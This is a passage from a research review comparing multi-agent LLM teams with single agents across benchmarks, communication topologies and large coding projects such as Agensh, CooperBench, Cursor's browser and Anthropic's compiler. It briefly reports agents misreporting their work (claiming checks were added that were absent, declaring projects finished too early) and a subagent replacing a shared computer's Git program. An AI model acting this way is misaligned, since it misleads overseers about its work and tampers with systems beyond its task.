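The strongest models in the 260 configurations date from 2025. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports a similar comparison from October 2026, with GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model built 50 complete web applications from written specifications, both alone and as a lead agent with up to five subagents at a time. Both setups ran at medium and maximum reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model does before acting. The score is the average share of interface tests that an application passes.

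| Model and effort | Score, alone | Score, team | Cost of team | Minutes, alone | Minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | 2.5 times | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | 1.8 times | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | 2.2 times | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | 5.1 times | 74.7 | 174.1 |

Only the first gain, 7.3 points, is statistically significant. It came from a model that already scored 78% alone. That is well above 45%, although a share of tests passed is not directly comparable with a share of tasks solved. The three setups in which a single agent scored about 90% showed no significant gain. The results therefore fit the general claim that teams help less as single agents improve, but they do not fit any particular threshold.

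Another way to spend more was to run a single agent at maximum effort. One GPT 6 Sol agent run this way scored 89% for $4.82 per application, while the medium-effort team scored 85% for $3.07. The single agent took three times as long, so the better choice depends on whether the customer cares more about quality or time.

GPT 6 Sol split the application among parallel subagents within minutes and tested the result itself. Claude Opus 5.5 usually began by writing down how the parts would fit together, then launched successive waves of subagents to build and test them, which is why its teams took longer than one agent. Much of the extra cost came from the harness resending each subagent's own history to the model with every call.

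Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 difficult mathematics problems. Independent agents solved eight (35%) and a team of four solved 13 (57%). A more structured organisation, which explored alternative approaches and had a team check each promising answer, solved 18 (78%).

### Speed when someone else divides the work

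These studies mainly measure how good the results are. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured speed, using teams of one to five agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team wrote 20 small functions for a mathematics library, a sales analysis or a program that draws graphics. The specifications and tests were ready in advance.

The versions differed mainly in how many functions formed a chain, with each function using the one before it. The chain had two functions in the highly parallel version, ten in the mixed version and 16 in the highly serial version, and the remaining functions were independent. Mieczkowski and colleagues used Amdahl's law to calculate a limit on speedup for each version, treating 90%, 50% and 20% of the work as parallel, respectively.

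In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions before the agents started and gave the whole chain to one agent. Speedup was greatest on the highly parallel jobs, smaller on the mixed ones and almost none on the serial ones. Even on the highly parallel jobs, the speedup was significantly below Amdahl's limit, although it was not significantly below the limit when Claude Sonnet 4.6's results were considered separately.

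The version published in *PNAS* in November 2026 puts the conclusion more firmly than the preprint. There, Mieczkowski and colleagues report that the scaling of teams follows the classical laws of distributed computing. The order of the three results does support the idea behind Amdahl's law, but the formula doesn't quite describe these jobs. It assumes that nobody else can work while the sequential part runs. Here, one agent can work through the chain while the others write the independent functions. If every function takes equally long, five agents could do better than the supposed limit:

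| Job | Functions in the chain | Amdahl's limit for five agents | Best possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 of 20 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 of 20 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 of 20 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

The teams that fell short of Amdahl's limit were therefore even further from what was possible.

#### Letting agents choose their own tasks

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own functions and sent one another messages. The median speedup fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical self-organised team was slower than one agent. Agents tried to edit the same file at once, rewrote work a teammate had already finished, and started functions whose dependencies weren't ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

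In one run, three agents all claimed the first function in the opening round. One of them planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. In another run, an agent sent the same message for 13 rounds in a row, saying it was still blocked.

One advantage of letting agents choose their own tasks was that teams spent less time waiting for the slowest agent. Each round lasts until every agent has replied, and with fixed assignments no other agent can take over a slow agent's work. The slowest agent typically finished 2.6 seconds after the average in assigned teams and 1.4 seconds after it in self-organised ones. This saving was much smaller than the time lost to conflicts and messages.

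The true gap between the two methods is probably larger than the gap between their medians, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that failed to finish within a set number of rounds and left out those that kept failing. Only self-organised teams needed repeats, 91 in all. On the other hand, a program that knew every dependency divided the work for the assigned teams. An orchestrating agent would have to work out the dependencies itself, which can go badly wrong, as it did in the crafting game.

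In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic similarly found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result, but run into trouble when they work as peers with no hierarchy.

The number of tokens used for a given speedup also varied. Self-organised teams used more tokens as they grew, but their speedup did not increase. Even with assigned work, teams on the highly serial jobs used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, to finish 1.13 times as fast.

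## Experiments on who communicates with whom

A harness designer can cut the time and tokens a team spends on coordination by limiting which agents can message which others. With fewer links, each agent has less to read, but information has to pass through intermediaries. That takes longer, and each intermediary may drop or distort some of it.

### What each shape costs

*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compares several arrangements of 15 agents. The table gives the calculated numbers of links for teams of that size and of handovers between the two agents furthest apart.

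| Shape | Links | Most handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next | 14 | 14 |
| Star, with one agent at the centre | 14 | 2 |
| Tree, with layers of 8, 4, 2 and 1 | 14 | 6 |
| Random graph with 30 links | 30 | usually 3 to 5 |
| Full mesh, in which everyone is linked to everyone | 105 | 1 |

If each handover has a 5% chance of losing a particular detail, the detail has a 49% chance of surviving the full chain and a 90% chance of surviving the star's two handovers.

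How mistakes spread also depends on who communicates with whom. An early mistake in a chain can affect every later agent. In a star, an outer agent's mistake reaches the others only if the centre passes it on, but a mistake at the centre can reach everyone. *Dynamic Generation of Multi-LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between spreading information quickly and having a single point of failure. A mistake at the bottom of a tree reaches the top only if an agent in each higher layer passes it on. In a full mesh, every agent reads the mistake in the next round, along with other answers that might expose it. In a random graph, the damage depends on how many links the mistaken agent has.

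Two studies of "chains" may test different communication patterns. In the chain that *Counterfactual Graph* tests, each agent reads the answers of all earlier agents, so the team reads 105 answers in total, instead of the 14 it would read if each agent read only the previous agent's answer.

### The collaborative scaling law

In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024) proposed that a team's quality follows a predictable curve as the team grows. They called this the collaborative scaling law, after the neural scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training.

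The MacNet system places agents on a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Each point holds an "actor", which writes, and each arrow holds a "critic", which gives instructions. For a small program, the first actor might write a draft, the critic might point out that users can't save their work, and the next actor would revise the draft. Where several arrows meet, the actor merges the drafts it receives. Agents pass on only the draft, without the conversation behind it, so later agents don't have to read everything said before.

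Qian and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, short programming problems, software projects and a task of writing sentences from a list of concepts. "Quality" is the unweighted average of the four scores, although they measure different things. The software score combines completeness, consistency and whether the program runs, while the sentence score combines grammar, fluency, relevance and logic. The table gives results for networks of about four actors. The last column excludes the multiple-choice questions.

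| Arrangement | Multiple choice | Short programs | Software projects | Sentences | Average | Average of last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 35 | 61 | 72 | 62 | 57.6 | 65.0 |
| Chain | 66 | 37 | 81 | 59 | 60.8 | 58.9 |
| Star | 45 | 55 | 77 | 74 | 62.7 | 68.7 |
| Tree | 34 | 49 | 80 | 77 | 60.2 | 68.8 |
| Layers | 28 | 49 | 76 | 72 | 56.3 | 65.8 |
| Full mesh | 68 | 51 | 78 | 55 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
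| Random graph | 69 | 52 | 81 | 59 | 65.2 | 64.0 |

The random graph had the best average and took 52% less time than the full mesh. Its lead comes entirely from the multiple-choice questions, on which the same model scored from 28% to 69% depending on the shape. Without those questions, the tree and the star have the highest averages, and the random graph falls just below a single agent. The single agent also beat all six shapes on short programs.

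Networks that branch out generally did much better than the same networks with the direction of communication reversed, which suggests that merging several drafts is harder than developing one draft in several ways.

#### The curve and the thousand agents

To study growth, Qian and colleagues doubled the number of actors from one to 64. They fitted quality with a logistic curve, where V is the number of actors:

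quality = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log V − α))) + δ

Quality starts near δ, rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off near δ + γ. The constant α sets where the rise is steepest, and β sets how steep it is. All four constants vary with the shape of the network. Qian and colleagues considered about 16 actors a reasonable number.

The claim of collaboration among more than a thousand agents depends on counting critics, since no network had more than 64 actors, the agents that write drafts. Each arrow between two actors has its own critic. A full mesh of 64 actors has 2,016 arrows and therefore 2,080 agents in all, while a chain of 64 actors has only 127 agents.

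A curve with four adjustable constants will fit many sets of seven points, so the fit is weak evidence for a law. A rising logistic curve also can't represent an inverted U, which Li, Gu and colleagues found with larger models. Longer outputs may account for some of the improvement. Outputs grew 7.5 times longer between one and 16 actors, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures favour length. Extra model calls alone don't explain the rise, because when they gave simpler methods the same number of calls, majority voting gained only 0.9% and levelled off at about eight agents.

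### Coordination problems on larger networks

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, used problems from distributed computing, whose answers a program can check. Each agent knows only its neighbours in the network and exchanges messages with them in rounds. The team must do one of five things:

- elect exactly one leader
- agree on a value, 0 or 1
- form pairs of neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours remain
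- sort themselves into groups so that no neighbours share a group
- choose coordinators so that every link has one at either end, with none to spare

On networks of 4 to 16 agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 80% of the problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 70%. With either model, the agents almost always agreed on a value, but Gemini solved only 73% of the coordinator problems and Claude only 40%. Grötschla and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of up to 100 agents, where its success rate fell to nearly zero on all five tasks.

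The scoring makes that fall steeper, because the whole network fails if one agent is wrong. If each agent independently gets its part right 95% of the time, a team of four succeeds 81% of the time and a team of 100 succeeds 0.6% of the time, even though the agents in both teams are equally capable. The transcripts also show coordination problems. Some teams settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbours.

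#### Changing only the shape

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, reran these tasks with 4 to 100 agents. They kept the model and prompts fixed and varied the network. Besides full meshes and hierarchies, they tested small-world networks (mostly local links with a few shortcuts), scale-free networks (a few agents with many links) and Delaunay networks (links between neighbouring points on a map). With 100 agents, trying to agree on a value used these resources:

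| Network | Rounds | Tokens (millions) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 3 | 2.6 | 15 |
| Scale-free | 11 | 5.7 | 12 |
| Hierarchy | 15 | 8.3 | 16 |
| Small-world | 15 | 10.7 | 17 |
| Delaunay | 19 | 18.3 | 23 |

The full mesh has by far the most links, but it used the fewest tokens because it needed only three rounds. It was also the only shape that reached agreement consistently.

The full mesh did badly on other tasks. When 50 agents had to form pairs, it scored 24% and the hierarchy scored 80%. Teams connected in a full mesh elected a single leader only when they were very small. On the grouping task, small-world, scale-free and hierarchical networks of 100 agents all scored 97% or 98%. Orogat and colleagues conclude that no single topology performs well across all tasks, and Qian and colleagues conclude the same from their own four tests. A general curve of performance against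 number of agents would therefore have to average over tasks that favour different topologies.

Orogat and colleagues attribute the failures to agree to sparse networks splitting into clusters that cannot merge. That can't be the whole explanation, since they allowed enough rounds for information to cross each network. In *AgentsNet*, agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on a value every time in sparse networks of up to 16 agents. The network's shape makes agreement harder, but its size and the model matter too.

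### When each agent holds part of the data

A team might need to communicate because no member has all the information. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks equally among two to 100 agents. Some tasks, such as finding the largest number, only require combining partial results. Others, such as keeping a running total across the agents' lists, mainly require exchanges between neighbours. The hardest, such as sorting all the numbers, may require information from every agent.

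The table compares one agent that received all the data with teams running GPT-OSS-120B. Scores are the percentage of correct answers, and the single agent's score comes first.

| Team size | Combining results | Neighbour exchange | Global exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 / 82 | 90 / 62 | 80 / 41 |
| 10 | 77 / 51 | 73 / 22 | 60 / 9 |
| 50 | 33 / 18 | 30 / 6 | 27 / 0 |
| 100 | 20 / 10 | 13 / 5 | 10 / 0 |

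The amount of data grew with the team, so the single agent's task became harder too. On the combining tasks, team accuracy fell from 82% to 10%, but most of that fall also occurred when a single agent did the task. The loss from coordination is the gap between each team's score and that of its paired single agent. As teams grew from two agents to 100, this gap rose from 15% to 50% of the single agent's score on the combining tasks, and from 49% to 100% on the global tasks.

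DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the three models, averaging 37% across all tasks and sizes, but it too scored zero on the global tasks with 50 or more agents. This may be partly because each agent sent only about 14 messages over a whole run, whether there were 20 agents or 100. In one run, an agent submitted its answer after contacting 28 of the 100 agents.

The agents often found a sensible way to organize their communication without instructions. When looking for the largest number, nearly all of them reported to one agent, which worked well. On global tasks, performance fell when one agent made itself the centre, because it had too much data to process. The best way to send messages depended on the model. DeepSeek scored highest when agents broadcast to everyone, and GPT-OSS-120B scored highest when they wrote to individuals.

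These results come from open models and from data small enough for a single agent to read. They provide little evidence about data too large for one agent, which would be the strongest reason to split it.

Communication matters most when agents have to act together. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), some tasks require teammates to act in the same step or shortly after one another. Removing messages lowered coordination scores more than removing memory or reasoning. Progress on the basic tasks changed little without messages, falling from 13.8% to 11.6% for a Gemini model and rising from 7.3% to 8.3% for a Gemma model.

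### Pruned and learned networks

If most links carry nothing useful, a designer can remove them. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgentPrune, which removes redundant links to save tokens. According to *GoAgent* (2026), AgentDropout also removes redundant agents and can make different cuts in different rounds. G-Designer instead generates a network for each task based on the task's difficulty. In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), each agent learns when to broadcast, question another agent, debate, check something with a tool, or work alone.

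Searching for the right network also uses tokens, and *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (2026) points out that many of these methods search from scratch for each question. If a search uses 200,000 tokens and the smaller network saves 5,000 tokens per question, the same network must be used for 40 questions to save as many tokens as the search used. A new search for each question would therefore use more tokens than it saves.

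Removing communication links between agents doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. In experiments by Qian and colleagues, random graphs outscored the full mesh on all four tests. Agents in the sparse networks tested by Orogat and colleagues did well at grouping but failed to agree on a value, so whether a link is needed may depend on the task. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that reducing the number of peers in debates did little to preserve variety if the agents then talked for more rounds.

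### Sharing discoveries without losing alternatives

Communication appears to help more on problems where one agent's breakthrough can help the rest. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents no roles and let them communicate through a shared directory. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, a team matched about four times as many independent agents, and the advantage grew with team size. The largest Sonnet 4.6 teams solved 8.0% of tasks, while the same number of independent agents solved 4.6% between them.

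The same pattern appeared in a contest to compress a program that recognises handwritten digits. Four communicating GPT-5.6 Sol agents reduced it to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best earlier solution. Both tasks give clear feedback. Park and colleagues found that independent agents can do better than communicating ones when computation is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

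Sharing can also lead every agent to pursue the same idea. Lattimer and colleagues call this an "idea basin" and designed their phased organisation to avoid it. That organisation solved 78% of their 23 mathematics problems, while independent agents solved 35%. This difference of ten problems is hard to attribute to chance. The team of four led by only five problems.

The main results are solve rates, reported without corresponding token counts or agent-hours, so they don't show whether the organisations had equal budgets. The phased organisation's extra exploring and checking could take more computation, which might explain part of its lead.

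Their other experiment holds the number of agents fixed at ten. In a task environment called ProgramLab, the agents worked either as one group or as separate teams, and performance was up to 13 percentage points higher with the better structure. Which structure was better depended on the task. A plateau measured with ten agents in one group may therefore be due as much to the grouping as to the number of agents.

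### Training agents for teamwork

Nearly all the teams described so far cooperate because they are prompted to. In Claude Research, for example, the prompt specified how many agents to start. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that developers would instead train models to cooperate. A trained orchestrator could decide for itself how many workers a task needs, how to divide the task and how to settle conflicts.

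*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system built at Sakana AI. In it, a model called the "Conductor" designs the communication network for a group of models from different developers. The researchers trained the Conductor with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

Whether such training moves the plateau depends on what causes the plateau. An orchestrator could learn not to start fifty agents on a simple task, and workers could learn to wait for missing data before answering. Either would reduce coordination overhead and might make larger teams worthwhile. But training an orchestrator would not shorten a chain of steps that must happen in order, or stop copies of one model from making the same mistakes. To find out whether the plateau has moved, researchers would need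 to test several team sizes before and after training, on the same tasks and with matched budgets, and see whether the curve flattens at a different size. Testing one size isn't enough, because training may improve small and large teams equally.

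## Many coding agents working on one codebase

Different agents can write different parts of a large program at the same time, and some of the largest agent teams so far have written software. The agents communicate largely through the code. When one finishes a feature, the others can read it, run it and build on it. Unlike voting, this work carries the risk that each agent's part works on its own but the combined program fails.

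### How agents share code

Most of these teams use Git, a tool human programmers use to track and combine changes. A shared repository holds the main version of the program. Each agent works on a private copy, usually in a separate series of changes called a branch, and merges its work into the main version when it is done. If two agents changed different lines, Git combines their edits automatically. If they changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and an agent or a person has to decide what the code should look like.

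A merge can also go through without a conflict and still break the program. Suppose one agent changes a function so that it returns prices in cents instead of dollars, while another writes an invoice page that expects dollars. The edits are in different files, so Git accepts both, and every invoice comes out a hundred times too high. Only a test that checks an invoice after the merge would reveal the mistake. A team therefore needs good tests as well as Git. It also needs a way to claim tasks so that two agents don't write the same feature.

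Private copies protect the code but not everything else on a shared computer. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a subagent that replaced the computer's Git program, so later Git commands ran the altered version.

Merge conflicts are common when nobody coordinates the work. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports on merging 747 pairs of changes that coding agents had proposed independently. The two changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs from different kinds. Ten unmerged branches form 45 pairs, so even at the lower rate about nine pairs would conflict.

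Warnings about overlapping edits may come too late to prevent conflicts. In a scripted test in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), n agents rewrote the same file at once, which caused n − 1 conflicts. A system that detected overlapping edits didn't reduce the number, because it warned agents only after they had made the edits. Scheduling the tasks in advance prevented all conflicts for teams of two to 32 agents.

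### From one agent to 1,024

Zhan and colleagues' experiment covered a wider range of coding team sizes than any other described so far. They used ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 existing programs that agents must rebuild from scratch. The agents can run the original program and read its documentation, but they can't see its code. Hidden tests check whether the new program behaves like the original. They chose the five hardest programs, including the document converter pandoc and the video tool FFmpeg, and gave teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild each one.

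Their system, Agensh, has no orchestrator. Every worker repeats the same five steps until time runs out:

1. *Gather context.* The worker reads the current code, its messages and other workers' findings, and runs the original program to look for features that nobody has rebuilt.
2. *Claim a subtask.* It posts a short notice, for instance that it is taking footnotes. Two workers with overlapping claims settle the matter by direct message.
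3. *Take action.* It writes the code in its private copy.
4. *Verify the result.* It runs the original and the new program on the same inputs and fixes any differences.
5. *Merge.* It adds its work to the main version and posts a summary. If Git reports a conflict, the worker fetches the latest code, resolves the conflict, checks the result and tries again.

The workers share files through a Git repository and can receive direct messages mid-task. They post claims and findings, such as how the original program treats an unusual input, as short notes in a common record. The prompt describes notes about failed approaches as the most valuable, because they save other workers from repeating them. The harness forwards every new note to every other worker, so each has more to read as the team grows.

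| Programs and team sizes | Hidden tests passed | Doublings | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of five, 1 to 8 agents | 19.31% to 20.68% | 3 | 0.5 points |
| Mean of five, 8 to 32 agents | 20.68% to 26.52% | 2 | 2.9 points |
| Mean of five, 32 to 128 agents | 26.52% to 28.78% | 2 | 1.1 points |
| Pandoc, 1 to 128 agents | 33.89% to 50.94% | 7 | 2.4 points |
| Pandoc, 128 to 1,024 agents | 50.94% to 55.06% | 3 | 1.4 points |

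The mean score rose by 9.5 points from one agent to 128, or about 1.4 points per doubling. On pandoc, the score rose by 17 points from one agent to 128 and by another four from 128 to 1,024.

The overall rise is more certain than the size of each step. Zhan and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) ran the same model on 30 randomly chosen ProgramBench tasks and found that two runs of the same setup differed by about 7 points on average. If the six-hour runs vary as much, chance alone could explain the last gain on pandoc. Averaging over five programs would reduce the typical difference to about 3 points. That is larger than the gains from one agent to eight and from 32 to 128, but much smaller than the overall rise of 9.5 points.

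#### What the extra agents cost

With the time fixed, total computation grew with the size of the team, but less than proportionally. This was because the harness started the agents one by one, to keep them from competing for the same tasks. It launched one every 30 seconds in the first hour and one every three seconds after that, so a team of 1,024 was complete only after an hour and three quarters. A team of that size could work for about 4,800 agent-hours, 800 times what the single agent had.

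Larger teams were faster at first. On pandoc, the team of 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour checkpoint, when only about 60 of them had started. The team of 32 first passed that level at the 60-minute checkpoint and the team of eight at the 90-minute checkpoint, while the single agent had not reached it after two hours. Forecasters can use these times to estimate a parallelization exponent, but only roughly, because the checkpoints are so far apart.

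Even the small team, though faster, needed more agent-hours than the single agent to reach 30%. The single agent ended above 30%, so it needed at most six agent-hours to reach that level. The eight agents had used nearly eight agent-hours by the 60-minute checkpoint and were still below it.

#### How the workers organised themselves

The logs show that larger teams cooperated in more elaborate ways. In a team of eight, workers rebuilding the molecular simulator gromacs agreed on how their modules would connect and then wrote them separately. In a team of 32, several workers approved a change to the PHP interpreter, but another found an input on which it failed, and the change's author fixed the problem before the merge. With 128 workers, some began choosing reviewers by experience, and with 1,024, several specialised in merging other workers' code.

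These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such cooperation happened or how much it raised the scores. Zhan and colleagues also didn't test independent agents as a baseline, so the gains may come partly from extra attempts.

### Two agents with overlapping features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation under stricter conditions. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents are assigned one feature each, and the features involve related code but are compatible. The agents have separate virtual machines and can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's code. After both finish, the evaluation merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

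In the baseline, one agent writes both features.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that fall may have happened simply because more features had to work. If each extra agent added another feature, and every agent succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent score, success would fall to 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The measured rates are lower, so coordination probably got harder too.

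Messages made up as much as 20% of an agent's steps. They reduced merge conflicts for most models but didn't significantly raise success. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to see why. In 42% of them, an agent had been told of its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100–104 of a file and later reported the work as complete, but the merged program didn't contain the check. Its partner had no way to find this out before the merge. In the remaining 26%, agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving questions unanswered.

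Successful pairs tended to make precise agreements. For example, one agent took lines 68–84 of a file, and its partner promised to insert code only after line 84.

#### Newer models

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) found a similar gap with Claude Opus 4.8. Its 155 tasks imitate two developers who give separate requests to separate agents. In "complementary" tasks, the two pieces of code have to connect, for example by using the same data format. One agent with both requests solved 86% of these, and two agents that were unaware of each other solved 57%. In "contradictory" tasks, the obvious ways to meet the two requests clash, though a joint solution exists. The single agent solved 62% of these, and the two unaware agents solved 16%.

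Telling an agent that it had a peer made little difference, and letting agents message each other recovered only a small part of the loss. Agents that took turns on the same code did better, succeeding about half the time, but they gave up the advantage of working in parallel.

#### Why the results differ from Agensh

Both two-agent experiments used a fixed amount of work and features chosen because they were likely to conflict. The CooperBench agents also stopped before the merge, so neither could repair the combined program. Agensh workers could choose unclaimed subtasks, see what others had merged and fix problems for hours afterwards. They also shared a single goal and had far more computation than the lone agent. The results are therefore compatible, since extra agents can help on a large project even if any two of them would do badly when editing the same function.

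### A web browser and a C compiler

Two projects from early 2026 show what such teams can produce outside a benchmark. In January, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reported that hundreds of agents at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, had spent close to a week writing a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* gave more detail about the harness in February. That month, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into processor instructions.

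| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | Hundreds, with a peak of about 2,000 | 16 |
| Duration | About a week | Two weeks |
| Cost | Trillions of tokens, no dollar figure | Just under $20,000 |
| Size | Over 1 million lines | 100,000 lines |
| Result | Displays web pages recognisably | Builds a working Linux kernel, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites |
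| Faults | Visible glitches, and some borrowed libraries despite the instruction to start from scratch | Slow output, unreliable assembler and linker, and reliance on an existing compiler for part of the boot process |

The peak of 2,000 agents comes from software writer Willison's interview with Cursor's engineer. The browser project had nearly 30,000 commits (saved sets of changes). Lin puts the highest rate at about 1,000 commits an hour. That rate would have produced 168,000 in a week, so the average must have been much lower.

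Neither product was ready to replace existing software. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive as writing that the browser "kind of works". The Decoder treated the browser's visible glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't simply reused an existing engine. Compiler expert Chris Lattner likened Anthropic's compiler to a "competent textbook implementation" in a review cited in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*. Carlini tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining faults but found that new features and fixes often broke what already worked.

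Cursor's agents also changed existing products. Over three weeks they moved Cursor's own code from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed Cursor's early checks, but Lin said it still needed careful review.

### Obstacles and remedies

#### Claiming work

In Cursor's first design, all agents had equal status and recorded their tasks in one shared file. An agent had to lock this file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without locking it. They spent most of their time waiting, and twenty agents did about as much work as one to three would have.

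Carlini's agents also used locks, but each lock covered only one task. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to the repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. An agent that held its lock for too long delayed only that task, whereas an agent that held Cursor's single lock for too long delayed everyone. Agensh workers never have to wait for another worker's claim, but two of them may start on the same feature.

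#### Avoiding hard tasks

After Cursor removed the locks and rejected only updates based on an outdated version of the file, the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for difficult features. Lin's next design had one agent to plan, one to lead the work, workers to carry out tasks, and a judge to decide whether to continue. This worked better, but every cycle had to wait for the slowest worker. Giving one agent both the planning and leading roles removed that wait but overloaded the agent, which began stopping at random and announcing that the project was finished.

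In the final design, a planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to another planner, which can divide that part again. Each worker completes one task in a private copy of the codebase and sends back a report with any concerns or discoveries. Workers don't communicate with one another. Lin also tried an "integrator" that checked all the work before merging, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it and let workers resolve their own conflicts.

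Cursor's experience seems to contradict Agensh's results, in which large teams of equal-status workers kept improving. The models may explain part of the difference, since Cursor mostly used GPT-5.2 and Zhan and colleagues used the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Choosing work is also easier in ProgramBench, because an agent can run the original program at any time to find another difference to fix. A browser project needs more decisions about what to build first, and Cursor's agents spent time on obscure web features until Lin changed the instructions.

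#### Sixteen agents on one bug

Carlini's agents divided the work easily while many separate tests were failing, since each could pick a different test. But compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. The team did no better than a single agent would have.

The remedy was a new test program that used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. In each trial, it compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had probably handled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the source of the fault. Different agents could then fix faults affecting different files at the same time. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular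 files together, and finding those took a further search.

#### Merges that break the program

Near the end of the compiler project, agents often broke existing features while adding new ones, so Carlini introduced stricter automatic tests that blocked such changes. Cursor had a similar rule that every commit must be free of errors, but one small mistake could then stop the whole team, and many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. Cursor therefore allowed a small, steady rate of errors and recommended a final repair before release. Allowing some errors keeps hundreds of agents working while a product is unfinished, and strict checks protect it once it is nearly done.

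Tests also need inputs that the latest change might affect. In one run by Lyu and colleagues, a team was rebuilding a compiler for the programming language Solidity when its main agent added an error check that rejected any text string followed by a line break, which occurs in every import statement. The agent then ran 27 tests but missed the problem because they all used one-line programs. In another project, subagents wrote the libraries for an interpreter of the language Lua while the main agent wrote its core. Most of the tests that the team failed and a single agent passed needed a connection between the libraries and the core that no agent had been assigned to build.

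### Comparisons with a single agent

Neither Lin nor Carlini reports repeated runs, or a single-agent run with the same total budget. Lin began with one agent, which lost track of the browser project and kept declaring success too early. That agent used an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, and a simpler harness, so its failure doesn't show what the team contributed. Carlini had tried the compiler project with earlier Claude models, but none of them could build a compiler that handled large real-world programs. Opus 4.6 could, so the better model evidently mattered.

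Lyu and colleagues provide the missing comparison on smaller projects, using an agent that either worked alone or could start up to 20 subagents. The single agent and the team each ran until they declared the program complete. The table gives results for 30 randomly drawn tasks from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, which asks agents to write a Python library from only a written specification. Lyu and colleagues calculated all costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices.

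| Model and benchmark | Tests passed, alone | Tests passed, team | Cost, alone | Cost, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

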